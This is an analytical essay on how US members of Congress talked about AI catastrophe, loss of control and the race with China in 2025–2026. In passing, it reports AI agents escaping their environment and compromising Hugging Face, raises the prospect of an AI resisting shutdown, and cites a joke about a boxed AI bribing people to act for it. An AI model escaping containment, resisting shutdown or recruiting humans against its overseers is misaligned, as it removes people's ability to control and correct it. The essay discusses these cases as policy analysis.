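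More seriously, Beyer did not derive his number from anything. He seems to have chosen a figure he thought was low enough for sceptics to accept, but some would reject it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AI. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, put it at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a leading AI scientist who now runs a company called AMI Labs, considered any number a wild guess and doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". They may not be estimating the same thing, since some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of control.

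Yoshua Bengio argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that such uncertainty favours caution. Without good arguments for dismissing the danger, he writes, rational decision-making leads to the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against grave harm before they have proof of it. This helps Beyer's case, but uncertainty alone cannot show that a danger is as likely as one in a thousand. To show that, Beyer needs some account of how the disaster would happen, and arguments like Foster's and Hinton's provide part of one.

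Another objection is about priorities. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepted that very intelligent AI could pose extreme risks but argued that more urgent harms should come first, especially as researchers face tighter resources. Beyer's multiplication cannot settle this, because spending the next million dollars on an enormous danger can still be a poor choice if nobody knows how to reduce it.

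### Sherman's new species

Sherman, a lawyer and accountant by training, was worried long before either of them. In a 2007 speech, he called intelligence engineered beyond the human level, whether by computer engineers or by biologists, "more explosive than even the spread of nuclear weapons". Experts had told the House Science Committee that a computer would exceed human intelligence in roughly 25 years, or about 2032.

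He also described how this could speed up, with people using intelligent computers to design more intelligent ones, which would then help design the next. He didn't know whether the result would be like HAL or like Data, the earnest android in Star Trek. He answered those who thought a malevolent computer would be harmless in a box by joking that some people would act as its hands in return for a good stock tip. His joke made a serious point, that a machine without a body can still pay or persuade people to act for it.

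Rep. Brad Sherman's more recent statement is on his office's page *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, about his bill to fund federal research into the danger. He warns there that AI could become a "creature" with its own objectives and might be more dangerous than China or Russia. The page is undated, but it calls *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, a recent best-seller, so it may date from late 2025 or 2026. Sherman also held up the book and recommended it at a congressional hearing, but the count excludes this because it happened at a hearing.

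Sherman has often compared AI to a new species. When our ancestors met the Neanderthals, he says, it did not work out well for the Neanderthals. The comparison shows how badly a less intelligent species can fare, but the Neanderthals did not build their rivals and had no chance to test them first. He also ties the danger too closely to self-awareness, as Beyer did when he told the forum that the smartest machines might be conscious. A chess program plays to win without being aware of anything. A more powerful system could pursue a harmful objective the same way, and research that looked mainly for self-awareness could miss it.

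Sherman exaggerates when he says that "virtually nothing" is being done about catastrophic risks, since several AI companies have teams working on them. His comparison of budgets is more persuasive. He asks for a few million dollars, while the country spends trillions defending itself against China and Russia, and even Beyer's one-in-a-thousand chance would easily justify that request. He was less accurate when he wrote that a future pause was unlikely. Axios reported that in 2026 OpenAI paused parts of its development of advanced models after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

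### Remarks outside the count

Krishnamoorthi was the senior Democrat on the committee that held the June 2025 hearing on competition with China, and he brought prepared remarks. At the hearing, he mentioned a report that OpenAI's former chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI, and said the company should build safer AI instead. Whether AGI is American or Chinese, he said, "it should not be released until we know it's safe". He also announced that he was working on a bill on AGI safety.

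In a less-quoted part of her remarks at the same hearing, Tokuda asked a witness whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could give rise to an "independent AGI or ASI actor" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). This makes it more likely that she was thinking of a danger to everyone and not only to the United States, although she raised both points as questions, not claims.

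Lieu has acknowledged that AI could "destroy the world, literally", a strong and direct statement, but it does not have a 2025 date. In July 2025 he said, "We are now entering the era of AI agents", which shows he was following the technology but is not a warning.

Wasserman Schultz said that experts who helped create the technology call it "an existential threat to humanity", and added, "We might want to listen." She may have said this in 2023, because her wording fits the expert warnings of that year, but this is a guess. Even if she said it in 2025, she was attributing the claim to experts rather than making it herself.

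### Does technical training explain the group?

Foster has a doctorate in physics, Beyer is studying machine learning and Lieu studied computer science at Stanford. In 2026 Beyer guessed that perhaps 25 of about 430 House members were seriously following AI policy. He said the others were serious people but were "not coming from technical backgrounds", MeriTalk reported. His comment suggests that members with technical backgrounds are more likely to follow AI policy, but it is only weak evidence that they are more likely to fear AI.

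Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is the clearest counterexample. He has a master's degree in AI and founded a video game company, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *How a new bipartisan task force is thinking about artificial intelligence*. In a 2023 article, which AllSides reproduced as *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI*, he described himself as the only member of Congress with a graduate degree in AI. He associated AI's supposed dangers with science fiction, sensational news and "evil robots with red laser eyes".

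Beyer's history also counts against the explanation. He was already taking graduate courses when he dismissed the open letter in 2023, and two years later he was frightened. His studies may have contributed to the change, but in 2024 he told Nover that he was learning "mostly math and coding", and the technology advanced a great deal in those two years. Sherman had been worried since 2007 without any technical training, and Sanders had none either.

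The group is also too small to show whether technical training makes members more likely to voice concern. Both members who certainly qualify have such training, but the count would be two of three if Sherman's undated web page is from 2025. Training may make more difference to the arguments that members use. Foster's comparison with evolution comes more easily to someone who has programmed a neural network, whereas Beyer's one-in-a-thousand argument requires only simple arithmetic.

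## Hawley, Greene and Murphy: superintelligence as a threat to human worth, work and self-government

Hawley, Greene and Murphy worried more about the people who would control powerful AI than about a machine nobody could control, which was Foster and Beyer's concern. The two Republicans and the Democrat agree on little else, but in 2025 all three objected that companies were pushing ahead with the technology at the expense of ordinary people, who stood to lose their jobs and their say in how it was used. None of the three mentioned human extinction in their main statements that year, so whether they belong in a count of worried members depends on whether the count includes dangers that aren't deadly.

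### Hawley at the National Conservatism Conference

On 4 September 2025 Hawley spoke at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, an annual gathering of the populist and religious right. He began with Gilgamesh, the king in a Mesopotamian epic about 4,000 years old. Gilgamesh comes to fear death and looks for a plant that restores youth. He finds it, but a snake eats it, and he goes home still mortal. Hawley took the story to mean that people are creatures, not gods, and that their frailty is part of their dignity.

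He then said that the "tech barons of Silicon Valley" were on the same quest. He thought money alone did not explain their fervour for AI, because many of them quietly believed it would "reinvent human existence". He traced this belief to Julian Huxley, an English biologist and eugenicist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957 for the idea that humanity could use science to transcend its limits.

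Hawley mentioned superintelligence in one sentence of a speech of more than 2,000 words. He said that the transhumanist vision was driving the race for AI, for AGI "and super-intelligence, and beyond", towards a day when humans are "no longer embodied beings at all" and live for ever in the cloud.

Hawley said America could not survive that quest, because the republic rests on the worth and liberty of the common man. He argued that transhumanists deny the common man's worth, since farmers and construction workers live by their bodies and have no place in a utopia "where all is silicon". He also argued that AI threatens the common man's liberty by giving more power to companies that already know almost everything about him, and that it may take his job. Hawley mentioned the country's 3.5 million truckers and a chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear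 within five years. (He didn't name the executive, but Dario Amodei of Anthropic had made that prediction in May.) He said the result would be a caste system in which genetically modified "perfect" humans rule over imperfect ones.

He made four proposals:

1. Guarantee every American the right to pursue meaningful work. Most jobs would be for humans only, including driving, entering into contracts and advising on critical medical treatment.
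2. Give people property rights in their data and let them sue companies that use it. He would also repeal Section 230, the law that shields internet companies from liability for what their users post.
3. Add guardrails. Companies would report each time they replaced a worker with a machine, chatbots would have to meet standards that protect children, and the government would inspect all frontier systems, meaning the most advanced ones.
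4. Let the states go on regulating AI while Congress makes up its mind.

Government inspection is the only one of these that bears directly on loss of control, because an inspector might test whether a system deceives its users or resists being switched off. Hawley gave a different reason for inspection, to "better understand what the tech titans plan to build and deploy". An inspector with enough access could look into both the companies' plans and their systems' behavior.

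When he spoke, he went slightly beyond his prepared text, warning, according to UnHerd (2025), that people who try to transcend their humanity risk losing it "and enslaving everyone around them". Even in this version, he was describing domination by humans.

The audience was on Hawley's side. WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* describes transhumanism as a common target at the conference, which one of the organizers had opened by declaring that "there is no such thing as a transhuman conservatism". The speech set Hawley against the two dozen technology leaders whom President Trump hosted for dinner the same day, a few blocks away. Trump sat next to Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Hawley was investigating.

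### How good is the argument from transhumanism?

Hawley's history is shaky. He made a great deal of Huxley's phrase "in a few of us human beings", which he took to mean that only an elite would rise to the new kind of existence. In the essay, Huxley used those words about the few people in whom the universe had so far become conscious of itself. Later in the same essay he wrote that the human species could transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity". Huxley did support eugenics, so Hawley had some reason to be suspicious of him. (UnHerd's report named the wrong brother, Aldous, whose novel *Brave New World* describes a society of engineered castes and would have suited Hawley's purpose better.)

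What a biologist wrote in 1957 is also poor evidence of what AI developers want today, and Hawley's prepared text names no living transhumanists. Some developers do fit the description, such as Ray Kurzweil, a futurist at Google who has predicted for decades that people will merge with machines and live indefinitely. Others want to cure diseases or sell software.

Hawley's answer to this was that AI "is fulfilling transhumanist goals whatever its boosters may believe". If that is right, the builders' motives hardly matter, and the remaining argument is about power. Rulers and employers have always needed ordinary people to grow food, fight wars and pay taxes, and people who are needed can strike or refuse. If machines do the work, their owners no longer need anyone's cooperation. Hawley only hinted at this argument in the speech. He came closer to making it in a public conversation in February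 2026, transcribed by Compact, when he said that nobody can be a free citizen without personal independence and that labour is "absolutely critical" to it.

Hawley (2026), in *Hawley Op-Ed*, rejected the obvious reply that a government could tax the owners and share out the money. He argued that paying a man to do nothing deepens his problem, because work is about dignity as well as income. This may be true of many people, but retired Americans are no less free for living without jobs, and they vote more reliably than the young. They have an income that nobody can easily take away. Hawley didn't address the harder question of whether a whole population could keep such an income once its labour was worthless.

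Hawley's argument also assumes that the builders stay in charge. If Hinton is right that a much cleverer machine would be very hard to switch off, the tech barons would end up in the same position as the truckers, and there would be no human ruling caste. Both fears can be justified if a few people first gain enormous power from AI and then lose it to the AI, but Hawley described only the first stage.

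### Hawley before and after the speech

Hawley's other public remarks that year gave little sign that he feared AI itself. In April he told a technology conference that the country needed a path for AI that was "liberty and prosperity-enhancing", according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *ICYMI* (2025). His office publicized the September speech four days after he gave it, choosing passages on workers, children and the common man and leaving out the sentence about superintelligence. His strongest words in 2025 on losing control of AI are in the bill he introduced with Blumenthal later in September.

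The prepared text appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many users take the danger of human extinction seriously. One reader there welcomed Hawley as an ally but said he "may not be as tuned into AI X-risk" (existential risk) as they were.

In 2026, Hawley said in Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* that meeting parents whose children had come to harm after talking to chatbots had convinced him "to my core" that Congress had to act. Asked at the February event for the greatest risks from AI, he put the replacement of workers at the top of his list and left the technical and national security risks to audience members who knew more about them.

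In the title of his June 2026 article, *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, "AI" stands for the people who own it, although the title sounds like a warning about loss of control. Under "safety", he discussed chatbots and children. He ended with the writer C.S. Lewis's warning that what people call the conquest of nature turns into "the conquest of some men by other men", and said that this was the final stake.

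He did not take up a case in which a system had escaped its owners' control until September 2026, when he wrote to OpenAI to ask about the breach of Hugging Face, as Rozen reported for Reuters.

### Greene and the "future Skynet"

Greene came to the subject through a clause in a budget bill. In early June 2025 she said on X that she had voted for President Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill without knowing that it contained the moratorium on state AI laws, and that she would vote no if the bill came back with the clause in it. FOX 10 Phoenix's *MTG says again she will oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill over AI* (2025) collected her posts. It also included remarks from a hearing on 5 June, which fall outside the count.

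Greene's best-known line was that taking people's land "to link the future Skynet" was "not very Republican". She used Skynet figuratively and didn't say that any real AI system would turn on people. Her complaint was about eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use, and would have applied equally to a railway.

Greene also wrote, as her own view, that "we have no idea what AI will be capable of" over the next ten years, and that giving it free rein while tying the states' hands was "potentially dangerous". She did not say there what AI might do. The harm she described in detail was unemployment. Her manufacturing district had an unemployment rate of 2.8%, and she thought AI could give it one of the highest in the country.

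Greene had a reasonable argument against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Nobody can predict what AI will be like in ten years, so it is unwise for states to give up the power to respond for that long. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance each year that AI causes some new harm that a state would want to legislate against. The chance of at least one such harm is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, over ten years, compared with 10% over one year.

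Two objections weaken the argument. The moratorium restricted only the states, so Congress could still have passed a law, though that is hard. A legislature that cannot predict AI may also write bad laws about it, which was part of the case for the moratorium. Neither objection addresses her point about the length of time.

Greene also wrote that she was "pro-humanity, not pro-transhumanity", three months before Hawley drew the same contrast at length. She had already shown a religious distrust of AI in May, when Grok, xAI's chatbot, wrote that whether she was really a Christian was subjective. She replied that the judgement seat belonged to God and not to "a non-human AI platform", as quoted in PinkNews' *Marjorie Taylor Greene argues with AI chatbot over whether she’s a ‘real’* (2025). She added that people who give up their discernment and depend on AI to analyse information "will be lost",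 which is close to passive loss of control. But she was also cross with Grok for what it had written about her, and she called it left leaning in the same post.

In July Greene criticized Trump's new executive order on AI for demanding rapid expansion with "little to no guardrails". Political Wire's *Marjorie Taylor Greene Hits Trump on AI* (2025) repeated Politico's description of this as her latest prominent break with the president. The rest of Greene's post, though, was about states' rights and data centres' water use, judging by the long extracts in AlterNet's *'Absolute threat': Marjorie Taylor Greene publicly breaks with Trump over key policy*.

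### Murphy's essay and his speech in Paris

Murphy went to Silicon Valley in March 2025 and met AI companies, investors, whistleblowers and academics. An aide told Axios that the companies and investors had said anything was worth it to beat China. In a Substack essay on 16 June, Murphy called this argument a "fraud". He argued that AI companies wanted profit above all, that they would destroy jobs on a huge scale, and that the country would "rot from the inside out" and let China overtake it.

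Murphy's essay and his office's announcement of it both use the word "existential", but neither uses it to refer to human extinction. In the essay, Murphy used it when describing the industry's claim that losing the AI market to China would be an existential threat to American safety. In the announcement, his office used it for risks to "America's economy and collective well-being".

Murphy went further than anything Hawley or Greene said when he wrote that every executive he had met admitted to having built "a machine that they could not understand or control". The claim is unusual because he attributed it to the builders rather than their critics. He named nobody and gave no details, so it is hard to know how much they had conceded. In the sentence before, he complained that companies couldn't explain how their language models reach conclusions. An executive could admit that without admitting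 that the model could resist being switched off.

Murphy's essay ends by suggesting that China might win the race "because we destroy ourselves along the race route". He meant that America would destroy its own jobs and values, though out of context the line could be read as a warning about extinction. In his scenario the Chinese survive to win the race, and he imagined them cheering.

Murphy made much the same case to students in Paris in 2025, some time after the AI summit there opened on 10 February, a date confirmed by a photograph in ECFR's *Regulate or stagnate* (2025). The Office of Senator Chris Murphy's *Murphy Delivers Speech on Dangers of Unregulated AI During CODEL to Europe* (a CODEL is a congressional delegation) does not date the speech, but Murphy was replying to one that Vice President J.D. Vance had given at an AI summit "earlier this year".

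In Paris he began with benefits such as faster medical advances and cheaper production. He then said that AI and AGI could destroy the "already fraying fabric" of the country, and that without rules "we won't have democracies" able to protect the things people value. He also feared young people would become more isolated as "robot friends replace real friends". In this speech he warned directly about self-government, but again not about people dying.

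Murphy told Perrigo (2025), in *TIME100 AI 2025*, that taking the threat to jobs seriously would be "good politics" for whichever party did it. On 29 September, at a Brookings Institution event on the pursuit of purpose in the age of AI, he warned that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs, according to *Murphy Addresses AI's Potential Impact on Jobs and Social Connection* (2025), Quiver Quantitative's AI-generated summary of his press release. Hawley had used the same figure that month. Reporters have described both senators as possible presidential candidates in 2028. Both had something to gain from talking about jobs and very little from talking about extinction, though that doesn't make either of them insincere.

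### "This is going to destroy us"

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against companies and government agencies. The AI carried out 80 to 90% of the work, and four intrusions succeeded before Anthropic stopped the campaign, according to Transformer's *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on*. Murphy wrote on social media the same day, "Guys wake the f up." He said AI was "going to destroy us—sooner than we think" unless regulation became a national priority "tomorrow".

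This was the most alarming thing he wrote that year, and he was speaking for himself. It is also vague, since "this" could mean AI-run cyberattacks or AI in general, and "us" could mean the United States or everyone. In the attack itself, the AI did what the hackers wanted, so it was a case of misuse rather than a loss of human control. On a cautious reading, he expresses grave concern in the post but doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence.

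Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Murphy was being manipulated. He accused companies such as Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies to get rules that would shut out open models, which anyone can download and run, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had also accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means bending rules to suit the companies that are supposed to obey them.

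Like LeCun, Dan Tentler, who runs the security company Phobos Group, doubted the evidence. He told Ars Technica, in remarks that Common Dreams repeated, that he refused to believe attackers could get models to do things "that nobody else can". His doubt looks weaker after the Hugging Face incident of 2026. The incident cannot confirm Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90% for the earlier attack, but it suggests that even if Anthropic overstated what models could do then, they could do it soon afterwards.

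Anthropic had an interest in frightening Congress if the resulting rules would hurt its competitors, and LeCun had an interest in reassuring Congress, since Meta had released its main models openly. Murphy was also unlikely to have been fooled, because five months earlier he had named Anthropic among the companies racing to release "job-killing AGI" and dismissed their talk of ethical AI as "whitewash".

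LeCun had a stronger point about whom regulation would burden. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for hackers and cut them off, as Anthropic did. The developer of an open model can't do this once people have downloaded it, so a law requiring such monitoring might in effect ban open models. That is a real drawback, but hackers will also prefer models that nobody is watching, and Transformer noted that some people thought it only a matter of time before open models could run attacks like this one. If the law exempted open models, its largest gap would be where the danger was growing.

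The Decoder reported no reply from Murphy. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, he proposed starting with watermarks on AI-generated content and keeping children away from chatbots. He said such steps give no advantage "to one company or another", according to his office's *Murphy In Munich On AI*. That partly answers LeCun's charge, though people who download an open model can often remove its watermarking. But neither step would have stopped the Chinese hackers, and both are very mild remedies for something he warned is going to destroy us.

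### Which of these statements count?

| Statement in 2025 | Form | What the speaker feared |
|---|---|---|
| Greene, "future Skynet", June | Figurative | Seizure of private land |
| Greene, "no idea what AI will be capable of", June | Direct | Unspecified danger |
| Murphy's essay, on what executives admitted, 16 June | Attributed | Loss of control |
| Murphy's essay, "we destroy ourselves", 16 June | Direct | Ruin of the American economy and culture |
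| Hawley's speech, 4 September | Direct | Rule by a technological elite |
| Murphy in Paris, undated | Direct | Collapse of democracy and social life |
| Murphy's post, 13 November | Direct | Unspecified destruction |

None of these statements is about extinction. Hawley's image of humans without bodies comes closest to an end of the species, but he was describing transhumanists' hope of living forever.

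There is still a good case for counting some of them, because superintelligence could do terrible and permanent harm without killing anyone. Hawley said that transhumanists want to rule in the common man's place "Forever". A permanent tyranny would leave people as little chance to correct the mistake as extinction would, which is why some philosophers, including Toby Ord, count it as an existential catastrophe.

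Nearly every member of Congress has publicly worried about jobs or children's use of chatbots, so counting those concerns alone would make the list too broad. A reasonable test is whether the member connected the harm to AI that matches or surpasses people, or to a loss of control. Hawley meets this test, but only because of one sentence. Murphy meets it more clearly, because he wrote repeatedly about AGI and reported that its builders could not control what they had already made. Greene barely meets it, because her direct warning was about unknown capabilities, and only the Skynet joke suggests which ones she had in mind.

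Murphy came closest to the fear that Foster and Beyer expressed, but he didn't follow it through. In Munich he said Americans were frightened of a handful of companies holding so much power that one person could change their lives with "a tweak to the code". But companies can use their machines to control everyone else only if they can control the machines themselves.

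## Members who saw losing to China as the greater danger

Murphy dismissed the race with China as the industry's excuse for pursuing profit. Other members also expected very powerful AI but concluded that the United States had to build it first. Representative Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, reached that conclusion reluctantly. Representative Rick Crawford, also an Arkansas Republican, and Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, were less reluctant. Two Republican senators, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, were just as keen for the United States to win the race, but neither said in his best-documented remarks of 2025 that AI would surpass people.

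### "The cat's out of the bag"

Westerman, a licensed forester who chairs the House Natural Resources Committee, became interested in AI through electricity. In CSIS's *Unleashing America's Natural Resources with Bruce Westerman* (2025), a think-tank podcast published on 9 April, he described "a new Cold War" over which country would reach superintelligence first. He said he was no expert, but the more he learned, the more he thought that "maybe humankind would've been better off" without the discovery. "But the cat's out of the bag," he said, and he believed the race had to be run.

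He didn't explain the regret. When one of the hosts said that AI had "Promethean vibes", after the Titan who stole fire for humanity and was punished for it, Westerman partly agreed, then turned to a presentation he had seen by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. He warned that if America lost to China, its financial and defence systems could be undermined. He may have wished AI away because it could escape control or only because an enemy could use it, so his wish is too vague to count as a warning about loss of control.

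His remedy was to build more power stations. He said one newly announced data centre would need as much electricity as three nuclear plants like the one in his district, and he wanted the government to issue permits faster.

### Crawford, Slotkin and the threshold

Crawford chairs the House Intelligence Committee. On 29 July 2025, after industry experts had briefed the committee's members, he said in a written statement that the leading labs "may soon achieve self-improving AI" (House Intelligence Committee, *Crawford*, 2025). He said the United States had to get there first because this might bring "an enduring advantage over our adversaries". To do so, he wanted the United States to have more computing power than China and to strictly control exports of the hardware.

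When Sherman described this kind of self-improvement in 2007, he worried about what it would produce, but the only danger Crawford mentioned was that China might achieve it first.

Slotkin, a former CIA officer, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York on 5 September. She had just visited Los Alamos, where the wartime Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, and thought AI raised some of the same questions about who should use it and under what rules. According to the prepared text (Slotkin, 2025, *CFR Speech*), she said that this time people were creating "technology that can become smarter than the humans who design it", and that private companies controlled nearly all of it. She wanted an effort as ambitious as the Manhattan Project. When she used the phrase "existential threat", which she insisted was no hyperbole, she was referring to the shrinking American middle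 class.

The Manhattan Project is an awkward model for a technology that might outsmart its designers. By Slotkin's own account, Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission years after the project began, and the rules for civilian nuclear power followed. Building first and regulating later is tolerable when the builders can keep the technology contained while politicians decide on the rules. The project also began as a race against Germany, which never came close to building a bomb.

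### Rounds, Ricketts and a misdated line from Mace

Rounds said at a lunch in October 2025 that the country had to win the AI competition with China "or else we're going to be speaking Chinese". His reasons, as reported in the Ripon Society's *Rounds Details Urgent AI Competition with China* (2025), were military. He said that American destroyers in the Red Sea had less than 12 seconds to respond to an attack, and that AI could detect attacks sooner. He also worried that China was adding more than 300 gigawatts of generating capacity a year.

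At a technology fair in early June, Ricketts said American innovators would beat China's state-run system if the government left them free to innovate, according to his office's *Ricketts at AI+ Expo*. He has also suggested that AGI may be the finish line in the race, but that remark has no traceable date. His and Rounds's 2025 statements would apply to almost any important technology, so they are poor evidence that either man expected superintelligence.

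Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, is sometimes listed with them for saying that if America falls behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". She said this at a hearing on 6 December 2023, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Mace Opens Hearing on White House Policy on AI* (2023). At another hearing in September 2025, she was much less certain, saying that some experts thought AGI was a few years away and others thought it was decades away "if it is even possible".

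The members' conclusions tended to match their existing work. Westerman's committee deals with permits, and Crawford wanted more computing power for the intelligence agencies he oversees. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." This is a reason to be wary of the members' argument about China, though it doesn't disprove it.

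### The case for building it first

If superintelligence is possible and more than one country can build it, the argument goes, the United States can't prevent it and can only choose whether to be first. This argument gained ground in the Biden administration, where, according to Transformer, officials adopted the ideas that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got it first would gain lasting dominance.

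A small lead matters because of self-improvement. If two countries were advancing at the same speed, six months apart, and self-improving AI made research ten times as fast, the leader would make five years' progress at the old pace before the rival reached the same point. The gap would stop growing once the rival sped up too, so for the advantage Crawford described to be "enduring", the leader would have to keep accelerating or use those six months to hold the rival back. With a five-year lead in military technology, a government might be able to do considerable damage to another country's defences.

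If one government is going to have that power, Americans have good reason to prefer their own, which they can at least vote out. The argument also addresses fears of losing control. A system that would escape from an American lab could also escape from a Chinese one, and it would be just as dangerous to Americans. If the United States stayed out, it would still face that danger and would lose its say over the precautions.

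Some people doubt that there is a race to win. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, the interviewer remarked that nobody could really be said to have won the electricity race. The comparison is fair for AI as a tool that spreads through the economy, but less convincing for self-improving AI, because electricity could not improve itself.

### When nobody controls the winner

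Mark Beall, the witness to whom Tokuda had responded at the June 2025 hearing, gave the most direct reply. In his written testimony, Beall (2025) said that the United States was in two races. One was the familiar contest with China for commercial, military and political advantage. The other was a race towards superintelligence, which he called unprecedented. He made the same distinction in his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, where he said that the second race was not between nations. If nobody can control the system, the country that builds it gains nothing from being first, a point Sanders later made too.

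Whether this defeats the argument for racing depends partly on whether a race makes developers more careless. In the invented figures below, a race does make them more careless. Superintelligence escapes control 30% of the time if both countries race, and 10% of the time if China builds it alone, without hurrying. In the races where it stays under control, the United States wins four times out of five.

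| Outcome | Both countries race | The US stops, China carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody controls the AI | 30% | 10% |
| China controls it | 14% | 90% |
| The United States controls it | 56% | 0% |

Racing by the United States cuts the chance of Chinese control by 76 percentage points and raises the chance that nobody is in control by 20 points. If American control does no harm, racing is the better choice unless losing control is more than 3.8 times as bad as Chinese control (76 ÷ 20). Someone who expects loss of control to end in extinction will probably think it is much worse than that, since people can outlive a dictatorship, but someone who expects a damaging accident will not.

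If racing adds no danger, so that the top row is 10% in both columns, then racing is better no matter how terrible loss of control would be. Crawford and Westerman can therefore favor racing without believing that superintelligence is safe, as long as they believe that China will build it anyway, and no more carefully than the United States would.

### Would China carry on regardless?

Mace made this counterargument in 2023, when she said that suppressing innovation at home "won't stop China". Thomas Mahnken, another witness at the June 2025 hearing, was more afraid of going too slowly and doubted that people in China were having a similar conversation about the risks, according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*.

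China's published plans suggest a different priority. Its main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, Transformer reported, and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. Nor has the government gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a serious state project would require. (Transformer's main funder is a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, so the publication isn't a disinterested party.)

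This evidence weakens the claim that China is already racing towards superintelligence, but it is less useful for predicting what China would do if it saw the United States getting close. The heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, have said they want to build AGI. Governments can also change their plans quickly when they are frightened.

American policy may affect the answer too. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 plan, and a Chinese participant complained that its opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If the participant was right, people in China were already having the conversation that Mahnken thought wasn't taking place, and American talk of a race was making it harder.

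Crawford himself later gave a reason to think that American restraint would slow China. In April 2026, he and Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused China of trying to win through smuggling, remote access to American technology and distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China*, 2026). A country that depends on copying American models would have less to copy if the Americans slowed down. It could still catch up in the meantime, so this is a much stronger argument for a slower American pace than for a permanent unilateral halt.

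An agreement that both countries could verify would avoid the choice in the table. By 2026 Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Transformer cited. Bessent, who had criticized Sanders for his discussion with the Chinese experts, was to lead the American side.

### Moran's attempt to do both

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, took seriously both the race with China and the race to automate AI research. At the June 2025 hearing, he asked about the strategic surprise that could follow if AI automated AI research. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger Zvi thought this was a good question but complained that the hearing as a whole was still too obsessed with beating China.

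Moran returned to the subject in an article he wrote after the White House released its plan in July, probably still in 2025. He wanted America to compete, but also to invest in overseeing automated AI research. He named two fields: interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI system, and control, the search for ways to stop a system from doing harm even if it tries to. Both were already in Trump's plan, so a Republican could ask for them without disagreeing with the president.

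Moran had the same threshold in mind as Crawford, but he wanted people to be able to see what was happening when they crossed it. The two aims can support each other, because a country with a six-month lead can use some of that time to check that its system is safe. A country that is level with its rival may feel it has no time for those checks.

Funding interpretability research doesn't oblige anyone to wait for the results. If the AI is ready before the research is, a government that fears China will be tempted to go ahead anyway. In 2026 Moran went further and introduced a bill with Lieu.

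### Who denied the danger?

It is hard to find an outright denial that humans could lose control of AI in members' public statements from 2025. Obernolte had mocked the idea of evil robots in 2023. Members who thought the subject was silly had little reason to raise it, and those who talked only about China may have rejected the danger or never considered it.

The clearest dismissal came from Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, who called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", as quoted by Transformer. He was rejecting the timing, which does not imply that people could control such a system if it came. His colleague David Sacks said that winning meant having the world run on American technology.

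This is a different race from Crawford's, but politicians could use the same slogan for two different chip policies. Denying China the best chips makes sense if self-improving AI is near, but America may do better by selling them as widely as possible if it isn't.

### Ted Cruz and the word "catastrophic"

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, described AI as a contest with China as early as 2016, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026). After a hearing with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in May 2025, he told a reporter that losing would be "catastrophic", according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. That September, while still hoping to stop states from regulating AI, he proposed letting developers test new products under looser federal rules. His committee's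 introduction to Cruz in *Will AI's Future be American?* described the aim as infusing AI with Western values.

A year later, Cruz was using the word "catastrophic" about AI itself. In September 2026 he wrote on X that he was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, on a bill to address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats" (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). He also talked about catastrophic risks on the television show *The View*.

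Cruz spoke the same week that Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused AI companies of racing ahead irresponsibly. But the bill was already underway by late July, when Thune told Reuters he had been working on it "for quite a while", Rozen reported. Public opinion may have made the change easier. In a Quinnipiac University poll that March, 80% of respondents said they were concerned about AI.

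Moran also wrote that week that Congress "cannot ignore the realities of AI". Slotkin has since proposed limits on military AI, including a ban on using it to launch nuclear weapons, while repeating that America must win the race, according to her office. Ricketts has shown no public sign of changing his position. In June 2026 he told a Senate hearing that a world in which China dominated AI would be "very bad" for everyone (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts on Combatting Communist China in the AI Race*, 2026).

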